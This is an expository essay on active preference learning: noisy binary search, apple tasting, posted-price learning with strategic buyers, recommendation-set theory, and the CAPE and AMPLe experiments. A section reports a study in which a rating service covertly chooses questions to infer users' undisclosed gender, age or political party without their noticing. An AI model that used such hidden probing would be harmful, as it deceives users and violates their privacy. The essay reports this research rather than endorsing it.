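People sometimes make decisions that do not match their own rule, perhaps because they misread a summary. Suppose this happens with probability p, independently each time, and the solver shows a halving candidate. The decision still has an entropy of 1 bit, but h(p) of that is uncertainty about whether the planner made an error. The rest is information about the rule:

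information per decision = 1 − h(p).

No other candidate does better, because if the rules that accept a candidate have total probability q, the first term is h(q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at q = ½. The quantity 1 − h(p) is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, which is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably transmit bits through a channel that flips each one with probability p. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats noisy binary search as sending through such a channel the log₂n bits that identify the target.

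| Decisions that are wrong | Most information per decision | Average decisions to find one of 1,024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 11 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 |

The last column is 10 bits divided by the information per decision. It is roughly the minimum for a solver that must be nearly certain of its answer. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give methods for ordered lists that come within lower-order terms of this minimum. At this scale, those terms matter. For a related search on graphs, in which each response points towards the target, they prove that the average is at most

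(E + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / (1 − h(p)),

where E is the entropy of the prior and δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong answer. With 1,024 equally likely targets, 10% errors and δ = 1%, this comes to 33.

Generalized binary search permanently deletes every rule that a decision contradicts, so a single wrong decision deletes the right rule. If 10% of decisions are wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is 35%. The solver could show each candidate nine times and go by the majority, which raises the chance of finding the right rule to 99% but takes 90 decisions. Nowak analyses a more efficient procedure that reduces the weight of contradicted rules instead of deleting them, so later decisions can restore a rule that lost weight by mistake. If his two conditions for halving hold with k = 1, the number of decisions remains proportional to log|H|.

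The two kinds of error need not be equally common. Suppose a busy planner accepts half of the networks that fall within the cost ceiling and 10% of those that exceed it. Each decision can then reveal at most about 0.15 bits, so finding one of 1,024 ceilings takes at least 68 decisions on average. The best candidate is now one that falls within the ceiling under about 46% of the remaining rules, rather than exactly half.

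### Errors that repeat and errors on close calls

Taking a majority vote assumes that the planner responds independently each time they see the same network. If they discarded it because its map was cluttered, they will probably discard it again, and showing it nine times would then reveal no more than showing it once.

For such cases, Hanneke and Yang group similar candidates and ask about different members of a group. The solver might show several networks with nearly the same cost but different maps. This averages out errors from one bad map, but it does not help if every summary gives only off-peak times, because the errors are then all in the same direction.

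People also make more errors when they are nearly indifferent. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) use a standard formula to model how people choose between two robot movements. The probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the first movement's value to the person minus the second's. At v = 0, people are equally likely to choose either movement, and as the difference grows they become more likely to choose the one they value more.

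The same curve can describe a planner with a cost ceiling. Let the probability of accepting a network that costs x million dollars less than the ceiling be 1/(1 + e^(−x/10)). In the earlier search for a ceiling of $300 million, the first candidate cost $513 million, and the planner would almost never get that one wrong. If the planner makes no errors along the way, the fourth candidate costs $321 million and the chance of error is 11%. For the next three, it is 25%, 38% and 43%. The chance of error rises because the search is succeeding. Once only ceilings close to the right one remain, every candidate that separates them also costs close to the right ceiling. To tell a ceiling of $300 million from one of $301 million, the solver gets about 0.0005 bits from each decision, even if errors are independent.

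A solver could stop before it reaches that level of detail, since it rarely needs to know the ceiling to the nearest million. Hanneke and Yang calculate how many decisions a given accuracy requires when errors cluster around indifference. They assume that the share of candidates with an acceptance probability within γ of ½ is at most proportional to γ^(α/(1−α)), where a smaller α means that close calls are more common. If costs are evenly spread, α is ½ for the planner above. To get within ε of the lowest possible error rate, a solver that selects from a pool then needs a number of decisions that grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^1.5 for a passive learner. Selection still helps, but the number of decisions no longer grows only logarithmically. At this level of noise, the star number also no longer matters much, and narrow ranges become about as easy to learn as ceilings.

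### Too many possible rules, or the wrong ones

Even the logarithm of |H| can be large. Each independent yes-or-no taste doubles the number of rules and so adds a decision. Identifying 300 tastes takes at least 300 decisions if none are wrong, or about 565 if 10% are wrong. Settling for an approximate answer may not help much. Hanneke and Yang prove that, in the worst case, the number of decisions must be at least proportional to the VC dimension of H, the largest number of candidates on which its rules can produce every combination of decisions. If planners discard any network that contains a feature they dislike, and there are 300 features they might independently dislike, the VC dimension is 300. Fewer decisions would be needed if some tastes tended to go together, but only for a solver that starts with information about that pattern.

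A large H also makes candidates harder to choose. Nowak cites a proof by Hyafil and Rivest that finding the best sequence of questions is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem. Even the greedy approach can be slow. With 1,024 linear rules on three features, it may have to compare about 179 million kinds of candidate. Biyik and colleagues estimate how much information a question would provide by using a random sample of possible goals instead of checking every one. They still consider choosing questions one at a time too slow for comfortable use, and report that participants in an earlier study complained about the wait. Their method prepares a batch of questions at once, which saves time but can require more questions.

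A smaller H is quicker to search but more likely to omit the planner's rule. Suppose the solver considers only cost ceilings, while the planner distrusts cheap bids and accepts only costs from $250 million to $600 million. The solver shows a network for $513 million, which the planner accepts, then one for $769 million, which they discard. After ten decisions it concludes that the ceiling is $600 million. Every decision fits that conclusion, but because adaptive selection chose each network to locate the ceiling, the solver never showed one that cost less than $513 million. If costs are evenly spread up to $1,024 million, it will mispredict 24% of future decisions, all on networks that cost less than $250 million.

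Nowak suggests a safeguard that divides the decisions into three equal parts. The solver uses one part for its usual search and another for random candidates, and picks the best-fitting rule from each. It uses the third for random candidates on which those two rules disagree, and keeps the rule that does better. After n decisions, the expected error rate of the rule it keeps is at most √(3/n) above that of the better rule, which is 10 percentage points for 300 decisions and about 3 for 3,000. In the example, the solver would probably still choose a ceiling near $600 million, because no ceiling fits better. But it would learn from the random candidates that about a quarter of its predictions were wrong, and could then consider other kinds of rule.

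If no rule in H fits well, even finding the best one can take many decisions. Let ν be the best rule's error rate. Hanneke and Yang prove that finding a rule whose error rate is within ε of ν takes a number of decisions at least proportional to (ν/ε)² times the VC dimension. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, getting within one percentage point of that error rate takes on the order of 100 decisions per unit of VC dimension, and getting within a tenth of a point takes on the order of 10,000.

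All of these results also assume that the planner's rule stays fixed, but planners can change their minds, for instance when a budget is cut. Suppose the ceiling moves up or down by $1 million after each decision, with equal probability. A solver that knew the ceiling exactly would need one bit to find out which way it had moved. An accept-or-discard decision provides at most one bit, so even an error-free decision would only keep the solver up to date. The problem is worse for a solver that deletes contradicted rules, because if the ceiling moves to a value it has already deleted, no later decision can bring that value back.

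### Goals that lead to the same decisions

The available candidates also limit what the solver can learn, however many decisions it gets. A cost ceiling can divide a pool of 200 networks in at most 201 ways, so many of the 1,024 ceilings must lead to identical decisions. Mussmann and Liang treat rules that agree on the whole pool as one rule, and Nowak does the same when the set of candidates is finite. This shortens the search because the solver doesn't try to distinguish between rules that agree on every candidate in the pool.

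Some differences between goals would not show up in any pool. Biyik and colleagues describe a goal as a list of weights on the features of an outcome. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves all of a person's true preferences unchanged, so they limit the overall size of the weights. Similarly, if a planner cares twice as much about everything and doubles the threshold for accepting a solution, the acceptance rule stays the same.

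Other goals lead to the same decisions only because of where the planner works. Suppose one planner wants less car traffic and another wants higher land values near stations, and in their city every network that achieves one also achieves the other. The two planners accept exactly the same networks, and a solver can learn to predict both perfectly. They would disagree in a city where the two aims conflict, but the solver could not determine from their earlier decisions which planner it was working for.

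## Whether informative candidates can also be useful ones

Planners use a solver to get networks they can accept, but they discard a halving candidate half the time. A candidate with a 90% chance of acceptance looks more useful, but the planner's decision on it yields at most 0.47 bits of information. So a solver that chooses candidates for information seems bound to make worse proposals.

The conflict is milder if discards matter more than the number of decisions. Collecting ten bits from halving candidates takes ten decisions, about five of them discards. With candidates that yield 0.47 bits per decision, it takes about 21 decisions, but only about two are discards. Each of those discards provides 3.3 bits, while each acceptance provides 0.15. Safer candidates therefore slow the learning, but the planner sees fewer bad proposals per bit.

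However, 0.47 bits is an upper limit, and the solver may learn nothing from a decision on a safe candidate. It then has to choose between showing a candidate that is likely to be accepted and showing one that would be more informative.

### When acceptances alone make information worth its price

Suppose a planner wants either speed or coverage, with equal probability. Only a planner who wants speed accepts the fast network, and only one who wants coverage accepts the broad network. Whichever goal the planner has, they have a 70% chance of accepting a third network, the safe one, each time the solver shows it. The solver earns one point for each acceptance and nothing for information.

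The solver can show the safe network in every round, or it can test first by showing the fast one. Whether the planner accepts or discards the fast network, the response reveals the goal, so the planner accepts every candidate after that.

| Rounds | Expected acceptances, safe network throughout | Expected acceptances, testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
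| 10 | 7 | 9.5 |

Over T rounds, testing first yields T − ½ acceptances and the safe network yields 0.7T. Testing yields 0.2 fewer acceptances in the first round and 0.3 more in every later one, so it is ahead after two rounds. A solver that scores each round separately would never test here, but one that maximizes the total would, even though it isn't rewarded for gaining information. The test alone therefore does not show that anyone trained the solver to learn about people.

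The number of rounds needed to make testing worthwhile depends on how likely the safe network is to be accepted. If that chance were 99%, testing would be worthwhile only over more than 50 rounds. Errors also delay the benefit. Suppose 10% of decisions on the fast and broad networks are wrong. Testing first then gives 1.32 expected acceptances over two rounds, fewer than the safe network's 1.4, but 2.18 over three rounds, more than the safe network's 2.1. The solver may also give later acceptances less weight. If the rounds continue indefinitely and each acceptance has less than 40% of the weight of one in the round before, testing is never worthwhile.

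The speed of the search becomes important when there are more possible goals. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely goals, a halving candidate is always available, and the safe network still has a 70% chance of acceptance. Finding the goal takes ten rounds and leads to five discards on average, so learning reduces the expected number of discards if there are at least 17 rounds. The central interchange leads to about 512 discards on average, so learning with it reduces the expected total only over more than about 1,700 rounds.

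A solver with this reward has no reason to learn more than it needs. If the planner's only rule is a cost ceiling, the planner always accepts the cheapest network, so a solver that always shows that network earns every available point without finding out where the ceiling is. Being useful and being informative also don't conflict when the solver's best guess is already informative. If the solver were 80% sure that the planner wanted speed, the fast network would be its most acceptable candidate, and the decision on it would yield 0.72 bits.

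### Recommending and asking with the same set

The solver could also show several networks side by side and let the planner pick one. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, proved that this can remove the conflict completely. Under their assumptions, the best set of k options to recommend is also a best set to ask about.

They measure a set S in two ways. Its value as a recommendation is the expected utility of selection, or EUS, which is what the planner can expect to gain from the option they pick:

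EUS(S) = Σₓ P(planner picks x) × (expected value of x, given that pick).

Its value as a question is the expected posterior utility, or EPU. Here the pick serves only as evidence, and the solver then recommends whichever available option looks best:

EPU(S) = Σₓ P(planner picks x) × (expected value of the best option, given that pick).

EPU is never below EUS, because the solver could always recommend the option the planner just picked. A question's value of information is its EPU minus the expected value of the best single recommendation without asking. This measures how much the answer improves the next recommendation, not how many bits of information it provides. An answer that eliminates many rules has no value by this measure if the solver would recommend the same network anyway.

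The proof depends on a result that Viappiani and Boutilier call the query iteration lemma. Take any set S. For each option the planner might pick from it, find the option that would then be the best recommendation, and collect these into a new set, T(S). A planner who chooses from T(S) can always take the option that their pick from S would have led to, and may find another they like better. The new set is therefore at least as good a recommendation as the old one was a question:

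EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S).

Let S* be the best set to recommend, and suppose some other set S were a better question. Then EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) > EPU(S*) ≥ EUS(S*), so T(S) would be a better recommendation than S*, which contradicts the choice of S*.

*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), the longer account, includes an example with four laptops, taken from earlier work. Two are extreme, one with a fast processor and hardly any battery life and the other the reverse, and two are moderate. Half of the buyers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life. The best single recommendation is a moderate laptop, with an expected value of 0.55. The two moderate laptops together have an EUS of only 0.6, whereas the two extreme ones have an EUS of 1, because each buyer finds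 the ideal machine. Any pair would reveal which type of buyer is choosing, so all pairs are equally informative as questions, but only the extreme pair is also the best pair to recommend.

The theorem is exact when people always pick the option they value most. It also holds for sets of at most k options if people pick each inferior option with the same small probability. Under logistic noise, where mistakes are more common between options of similar value, the best recommendation set is only nearly the best question. For pairs, its EUS falls short of the best possible EPU by at most 0.279/γ, where a higher γ means fewer mistakes. In one example with values between 0 and 1, the same pair is best for both purposes at γ = 10. At γ = 1 the best pairs differ, but the shortfall is only 0.015.

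Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated users with a database of 187 rental apartments. When users answered without errors, asking them to choose between pairs identified the best apartment in roughly 10 to 15 questions. The theorem also saves computation. For 506 options, they estimated that an exact search would take two weeks for the best question and two days for the best recommendation set. Repeatedly replacing S with T(S) took 0.05 seconds, though this shortcut can stop at a set that is not the best.

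The lemma also implies that synthesis does not need imaginary options, because replacing an option that does not exist with the best real one never makes a set a worse question. This is consistent with the earlier case in which networks too fast to build revealed a planner's weights in about ten decisions, because the theorem considers only the next recommendation, while those networks were useful for learning a whole rule over many rounds.

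That limit can matter a lot. Suppose there are 1,024 possible interchange sites, and a network is worth 1 to a planner who wants its site and 0 to everyone else. There are also crude networks that each serve one part of the city and are worth 0.001 to planners whose preferred site is in that part. Two site-specific networks have an EUS of 1/512, or about 0.002, so they are a better recommendation than a crude northern network and a crude southern one. Both pairs have an EPU of 1/512, so they are equally good questions over one step. But choices between crude networks for smaller and smaller parts of the city find the site in ten rounds, while choices between site-specific networks can take hundreds.

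### One candidate against the option to discard

The theorem may not cover accept-or-discard decisions, even though they are also choices between two options, because one option is always "discard" and the solver cannot replace it.

Suppose again that a planner is equally likely to want speed or coverage. The fast network is worth 1 to a planner who wants speed and −1 to one who wants coverage, and these values are reversed for the broad network. A compromise network is worth 0.7 to both, and discarding is worth 0. Planners make no errors.

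| Options the planner sees | Value as a recommendation (EUS) | Value as a question (EPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise or discard | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fast or discard | 0.5 | 1 |
| Broad or discard | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast or broad | 1 | 1 |

When the solver shows one candidate at a time, the compromise is the best candidate to recommend but the least informative one to show, so the theorem does not carry over. The proof fails at the replacement step, which starts from "fast or discard", keeps the fast network for planners who accept it, and replaces "discard" with the broad network for those who do not. This produces the set in the last row of the table, which the solver is not allowed to show.

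The conflict arises only because there is a good compromise. If the compromise were worth less than 0.5, the fast network would be the best single candidate on both measures. Letting the planner choose between two networks also removes the conflict here, even if the planner can still discard both.

### Learning only from the candidates the planner sees

The theorem compares sets for a single round, while research on "apple tasting" counts the mistakes a learner makes over a whole pool. The name comes from a learner who must sort good apples from bad but can check an apple only by eating it. In the transit case, the solver goes through n networks, shows or withholds each one, and sees the planner's decision only on those it shows. It makes a mistake when it shows a network that the planner discards, or withholds one that the planner would have accepted.

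In *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), the environment picks the order of the items. One example is a spam filter, which may never get feedback that it has hidden a legitimate message. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner pick the order instead, and compares this to a company that learns which features of an application matter by choosing which applicants to interview. The self-directed version is closer to a solver selecting from a pool.

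Devale and colleagues prove that if some rule in H fits all of the planner's decisions, the worst-case number of mistakes must grow with n in one of four ways. Three properties of H determine which one. Two of them, the VC dimension and the centred star number, appeared earlier. The third is the self-directed dimension, the worst-case number of mistakes an ideal learner would make if it chose the order of the items and saw the right answer for every item, including those it withheld.

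| Mistakes among n candidates | Condition on H | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At most a constant | Centred star number and self-directed dimension both finite | Cost ceilings |
| Growing without limit, but no faster than log n | Centred star number finite, self-directed dimension infinite | An artificial construction |
| About √n, apart from logarithmic factors | VC dimension finite, centred star number infinite | One acceptable interchange site, with no limit on the number of sites |
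| Proportional to n | VC dimension infinite | Unlimited independent tastes |

Cost ceilings are the easiest case. The solver shows the cheapest network first and moves up in price until the planner discards one, then withholds everything more expensive. However many networks there are, the planner discards at most one, but the search may take hundreds of decisions. Binary search would find the same ceiling in far fewer decisions, but the planner would discard about half the networks shown.

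The interchange is harder because a solver cannot approach the right site gradually. Devale and colleagues prove this with d blocks of d identical items, where at most one block is good. If d is 32, there are 32 sites with 32 interchangeable networks at each, or 1,024 networks in total. A solver that tries only a few sites risks withholding 32 acceptable networks, but if it tries many, it gets a discard at nearly every one. They show that no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 21 mistakes on average.

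Their method for this third case first sets aside every rule that accepts very few of the remaining networks. If one of those rules is right, showing nothing withholds only a few acceptable networks. The method then shows the network that the largest share of the other rules accept, so a discard eliminates many of those rules.

When the centred star number is finite, the solver can use a faster method. It enlarges H by adding combined rules, each of which accepts anything that at least one of its component rules accepts. Mathematicians have proved that in a family of this kind, some item belongs to at least 38% of the members. The solver always shows the network that the most rules in the enlarged set accept, so each discard eliminates at least 38% of them, and the number of discards grows only with log n. The solver can choose the most widely acceptable candidate every time, rather than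 one that splits the rules evenly, because acceptances carry no penalty.

The learner loses much of this advantage if the environment picks the order. Raman and colleagues found only three possible rates for mistakes over T rounds: constant, proportional to √T and proportional to T. Chase and Mehalel (2025) found the same three rates in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* for learners that make no random choices, although such learners may make somewhat more mistakes. For cost ceilings that can be any amount, the number of mistakes goes from constant to proportional to T, because the solver can no longer start with the cheapest network and move up. The environment can keep presenting networks that cost more than any the planner is known to accept and less than any they are known to reject, and the solver may be wrong whether it shows or discards them.

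Raman and colleagues also show that the number of mistakes depends on which response is rare. A learner that shows everything makes at most one mistake if the planner accepts every site except one, but the number of mistakes can grow with √T if the planner accepts only one site. The two cases would be equally easy if the learner saw every answer, because swapping accept and reject turns one into the other.

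The favourable rates also require decisions without errors. If no rule in H fits all the decisions, Devale and colleagues count how many more mistakes the solver makes than the best rule in H. This excess is about √n even for cost ceilings, and it is still proportional to n if the VC dimension is infinite.

### Sellers who learn from sales and refusals

Apple tasting treats all acceptances as equally valuable, but a contractor whose fee rises with a network's cost would rather the planner accept an expensive network. Economists and computer scientists study the equivalent problem for a seller who posts a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts it. The IEEE Computer Society, in its *Test of Time 2003 Award*, credits Robert Kleinberg and Thomson Leighton with founding the study of learning from posted prices. They measured regret, the revenue a seller loses by having to learn what buyers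 will pay. They considered buyers who all value the item equally, buyers whose values are drawn at random from one distribution, and buyers whose values an adversary fixes in advance.

When all buyers have the same value, binary search finds it quickly but is not the most profitable method, because a refusal loses the whole sale, while a price slightly below the value loses only the difference between the two. If the seller has 65,536 offers to make and knows that the value lies between 0.5 and 1, binary search needs 15 offers to find it to within 1/65,536, and buyers refuse about half of those 15.

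The seller can do better with small steps. If the value lies within an interval of length Δ, the seller starts near the bottom and raises the price by Δ² at a time until a buyer refuses. This takes at most 1/Δ offers, and each accepted offer is too low by at most Δ, so underpricing costs at most 1 in total. The refusal costs at most 1 more and leaves an interval of length Δ². Repeating this stage shrinks the length from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, with at most four refusals. Squaring the number of offers adds only one stage, so the total loss grows with log log T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) gives the matching lower bound, which is that any pricing algorithm loses at least a constant times log log T for some value.

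Sellers lose much more revenue while learning when buyers' values are random, because the next buyer may have a different value and so one sale or refusal reveals little. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) recounts Kleinberg and Leighton's result that, with T buyers, the loss cannot in general grow more slowly than √T. Under some assumptions about demand, a simple method keeps the loss to the order of √(T log T). The seller picks about (T/log T)^(1/4) prices, which is nine for 65,536 buyers, and keeps trying whichever could plausibly bring in the most revenue.

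Later work lets the item change from round to round, as a solver's candidates do. Suppose the buyer's value is a weighted sum of the item's features plus random noise. A seller who knows the exact distribution of the noise can keep the loss to the order of log T, but one who does not know how large the noise tends to be can lose at least on the order of √T.

Some sellers can learn without sacrificing any profit. *Guarantees in Price Experimentation* (Malladi, 2025) studies a firm that sets a price each period and sees how many units it sells. The strategy with the best guaranteed profit is to set each price as if demand were the flattest conceivable line through the last price and quantity. Under this strategy, prices and profits rise from period to period. But a quantity gives the firm far more information than a single acceptance or refusal would.

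### People who discard good candidates on purpose

All of these methods assume that buyers accept any price below their value. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that a buyer who deals with the same seller repeatedly may refuse a good price now to get a lower one later. Their main example is online advertising, where the same advertiser may buy thousands of placements a day, often with no rival bidder. They also cite evidence that advertisers in search auctions behave strategically, which reduces the seller's revenue.

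A planner could do the same. Suppose a planner has a ceiling of $300 million but would prefer to spend less, and knows that the solver is running the binary search over 1,024 ceilings. The planner responds as if the ceiling were $100 million. They discard the first network, at $513 million, as they would have anyway. In the next nine rounds they discard five networks that they could have accepted, at $257 million, $129 million, $113 million, $105 million and $101 million. The solver concludes that the ceiling is $100 million and proposes nothing more expensive from then on.

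Methods for handling random errors do not help, because all ten decisions fit a rule in H perfectly. Amin and colleagues note that a seller who learns faster is also misled faster. The misled seller still does well by the usual measure of regret, because the low price is the best one against a buyer who refuses everything higher. They therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

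Whether bluffing benefits the buyer depends on how patient the buyer is. Amin and colleagues weight a purchase in round t by γ^(t−1) and call the sum of these weights the buyer's horizon. For γ = 0.9, the horizon is at most 10, however many rounds there are. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, strategic regret is at least proportional to this horizon. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, the horizon equals the number of rounds, so every algorithm's worst-case strategic regret grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

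A seller can make bluffing unattractive to impatient buyers. One of their algorithms starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. Over 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. Because accepting never leads to a higher price and refusing gains so little, an impatient buyer soon starts to accept. If the buyer has γ = 0.9 and the highest possible value, the seller is guaranteed to lose at most about 4,000 out of a possible 10,000. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* improves on this considerably with an algorithm that, if γ is at most ½, keeps the loss to the order of log log T, the same as for a truthful buyer.

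This protection slows the seller's learning because the algorithm avoids the large steps that make binary search fast. A solver that faced strategic planners would also have to learn more slowly.

Strategic refusal also requires a returning buyer. Amin and colleagues explain that if every offer goes to a new buyer, and the price depends only on earlier buyers' responses, nobody gains by refusing a good price. The responses are then truthful, but they describe a population instead of one person. A returning planner who doesn't know that the solver learns from discards also has no reason to bluff, so responses from such planners may be more reliable than those from planners who do know.

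## Experiments with systems built to choose informative questions

Film recommendation services provide a close precedent for a solver whose user doesn't know that it learns from discards. These services routinely ask new users to rate a few films so they can recommend others. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) showed how a service could choose those films to find out something the user had declined to disclose, such as gender, age group or political party. The user would see what looked like an ordinary request for ratings.

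### Ratings that reveal a private attribute

The method first learns from the ratings of users who have disclosed the attribute. It treats each rating as the sum of how well the film suits the user's own tastes, how much the user's group tends to favour the film, and random noise. The service can then ask new users about films in a fixed order, starting with those on which the two groups differ most, or it can choose each film adaptively. For every film the user has not yet rated, the adaptive version calculates the chance that it would still misclassify the user after seeing the rating, averaged over the ratings the user might give. It asks about the film for which this chance is lowest.

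Bhagat and colleagues tested both versions on film ratings from about 6,000 MovieLens users and 26,000 Flixster users, and on ratings of 50 television shows by 992 people in the United States. They hid the attribute for some users, then revealed those users' existing ratings one at a time, in the order the method requested. After ten ratings, their methods classified users 3% to 20% more accurately than the alternatives, depending on the data. After 20 films, accuracy was fairly close to that of other classifiers given a user's complete history, which included 100 films or more for about half of the MovieLens users.

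The fixed order did about as well as the adaptive method at predicting political party and the gender of MovieLens users, because some items divided the groups so sharply that earlier ratings hardly affected which item to ask about next. The fixed order did worst at predicting gender from television shows, because no show separated men and women well.

The hidden question also did little harm to the recommendations. Bhagat and colleagues set aside ten ratings per user and predicted them from the ratings the method had collected. The adaptive method's errors were close to those from randomly chosen items and from a strategy designed to learn tastes quickly, so a user could hardly have noticed the hidden purpose from the quality of the recommendations.

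This is better evidence than a simulation, because the ratings came from real people and include their inconsistencies. But those people had chosen what to watch and rate, and the method could query only items they had rated. A replay also cannot show whether a live user would have become suspicious of the sequence. The method had to distinguish between only two hypotheses, which takes at most one bit of information.

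### CAPE and its five questions

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, worked with a much larger space. Their system, CAPE, asks questions to learn how a user likes a problem explained, such as the level of detail, the tone or the number of real-world examples. They used 100 problems from each of four domains (medicine, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense), with 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE considered 15 criteria for each problem and could ask about five of them, but a typical user cared about only two to four. A language model played the user and answered each question by giving a rating from 1 to 5 or saying it had no strong preference.

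CAPE does most of its learning in advance, using other users' complete profiles to find which ratings go together. For instance, users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It uses only linear regression, with about 12,000 parameters in total. For each new user, CAPE asks a question, updates its predictions for all the other criteria and uses them to pick the next question. After five answers, it passes a full predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the explanation.

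Bose and colleagues scored how well each explanation fitted the user. On their scale, 0 corresponds to an explanation written with no information about the user, and 100 to one written with the user's true profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
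| Average user's profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Untrained language model, five questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |

For the second row, Bose and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to ask questions and rewarded it according to how well the final explanation fitted the user. The reward comes only at the end, so it doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 20 criteria to choose from, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions, so finding good ones by trial and error is slow.

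CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning is weak evidence for the value of asking good questions. Assuming that every user is average, and asking nothing, already scored seven points higher than reinforcement learning, and CAPE's five questions added only about five more.

The same caution applies to comparing how many questions each method needs. In social reasoning and common sense, the reinforcement-learning system scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. It was also well below the score for asking nothing in both domains, so CAPE was ahead before its first question.

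### How much the choice of questions contributed

CAPE adapted its questions to users' answers more than the language model trained with reinforcement learning did. Bose and colleagues took pairs of users with the same history who gave different answers to the same question, and checked whether the next question differed. It differed 39% to 62% of the time with CAPE, depending on the domain, and 0% to 28% of the time with the reinforcement-learning system. In mathematics, the reinforcement-learning system asked every user the same questions. In one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. In the conversation that Bose and colleagues print from that problem, the user had no strong preference on four of the five criteria that came up.

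However, a model can change its questions in response to answers without asking good ones. Another language model in the comparison, trained to be a better conversational partner in general, changed its follow-up question 44% of the time in mathematics, compared with 39% for CAPE. Its explanations scored only 26, because its questions moved between general topics such as the user's background.

Bose and colleagues also removed parts of CAPE to see which mattered. Without the learned links between criteria, performance stayed close to that of the average profile however many questions the system asked. With the links but randomly chosen questions, five answers closed 21% of the gap that the average profile left. Adaptive selection raised this to 24%, which random questions reached after six answers, so it saved each user about one question.

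Even that may be an overstatement. The judge's raw scores run from 1 to 5, and the best adaptive rule beat random questions by 0.01 in every domain, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. The rule described in earlier sections, which chooses the question with the greatest expected information, scored slightly below random in mathematics and the same as random in social reasoning.

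Selection may matter so little here because the criteria are strongly linked. If so, an answer about almost any of them helps predict the rest, and a random question is already a good one. All the rules Bose and colleagues tried also chose one question at a time, without planning later ones. They expect planning to help more when the system can ask only a few of many possible questions, or has a weaker model of its users.

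### What a solver without human data would be missing

The version of CAPE with no links between criteria is the closest of these to a solver that starts with no human data. Suppose a user cares about three of 15 criteria, every set of three is equally likely, and the user's answer about one criterion gives no information about their ratings on the others. Five questions then identify one of the three on average, and miss all of them 26% of the time. Choosing the questions carefully doesn't help, because the remaining criteria are always equally likely to matter to the user.

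This is a serious handicap for questions of taste, but less so for goals whose structure comes from the problem. If a planner's rule is a cost ceiling, the solver can run its binary search without surveying other planners, as long as it considers that the rule might be a ceiling. A solver can also learn from physics that more stops make a line slower, but not whether planners who want more stops also tend to dislike elevated track.

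A solver could collect that kind of information from its own users. CAPE had 80 training problems per domain and 50 users per problem, or about 4,000 profiles per domain. At 15 ratings per profile, that would take 60,000 answers per domain. That is far too many for one planner, but not for a product with thousands of users, and fewer profiles might be enough. The solver would then be using human data, and later users would need to make fewer decisions because of what it had learned from earlier ones.

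CAPE's results may also overstate how much population data helps. The training and test profiles came from the same benchmark, and simulated people may have tidier preferences than real ones. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences can be noisy, be inconsistent and change over time, and that their experiments did not test this.

### Comparisons with unreliable answers

Other experiments found larger gains from selection. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a system based on generalized binary search. AMPLe shows a simulated user two responses from a language model and asks which is better. The user's goal is a set of weights on three or four attributes, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. AMPLe picks the pair for which it estimates that the user is about equally likely to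 prefer either response.

AMPLe also differs from earlier systems in how it learns from answers. The usual update assumes logistic noise and adjusts the probabilities of the possible weights along a smooth curve. AMPLe instead multiplies each probability by one of two numbers, such as 0.9 if the weights agree with the answer and 0.1 if they don't. Like Nowak's procedure for noisy decisions, it can therefore recover from a wrong answer.

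Oh and colleagues used the estimated weights to generate personalized responses and compared the results.

| Comparison | Share won by the first method |
|---|---|
| Chosen against random pairs, both with AMPLe's update | 75.7% |
| Chosen against random pairs, both with the usual update | 47.6% |
| Random pairs with AMPLe's update against chosen pairs with the usual update | 60.6% |

Choosing the pairs helped a great deal with AMPLe's update but not at all with the usual one, and random pairs with AMPLe's update beat chosen pairs with the usual one. Oh and colleagues trace the problem to a bias in the usual update, which can push the estimate towards putting all the weight on one attribute. They prove that with this update and random pairs, the estimate may never approach the true weights, however many answers the system collects. A solver could therefore choose very informative candidates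 and still learn little if it interprets the decisions badly.

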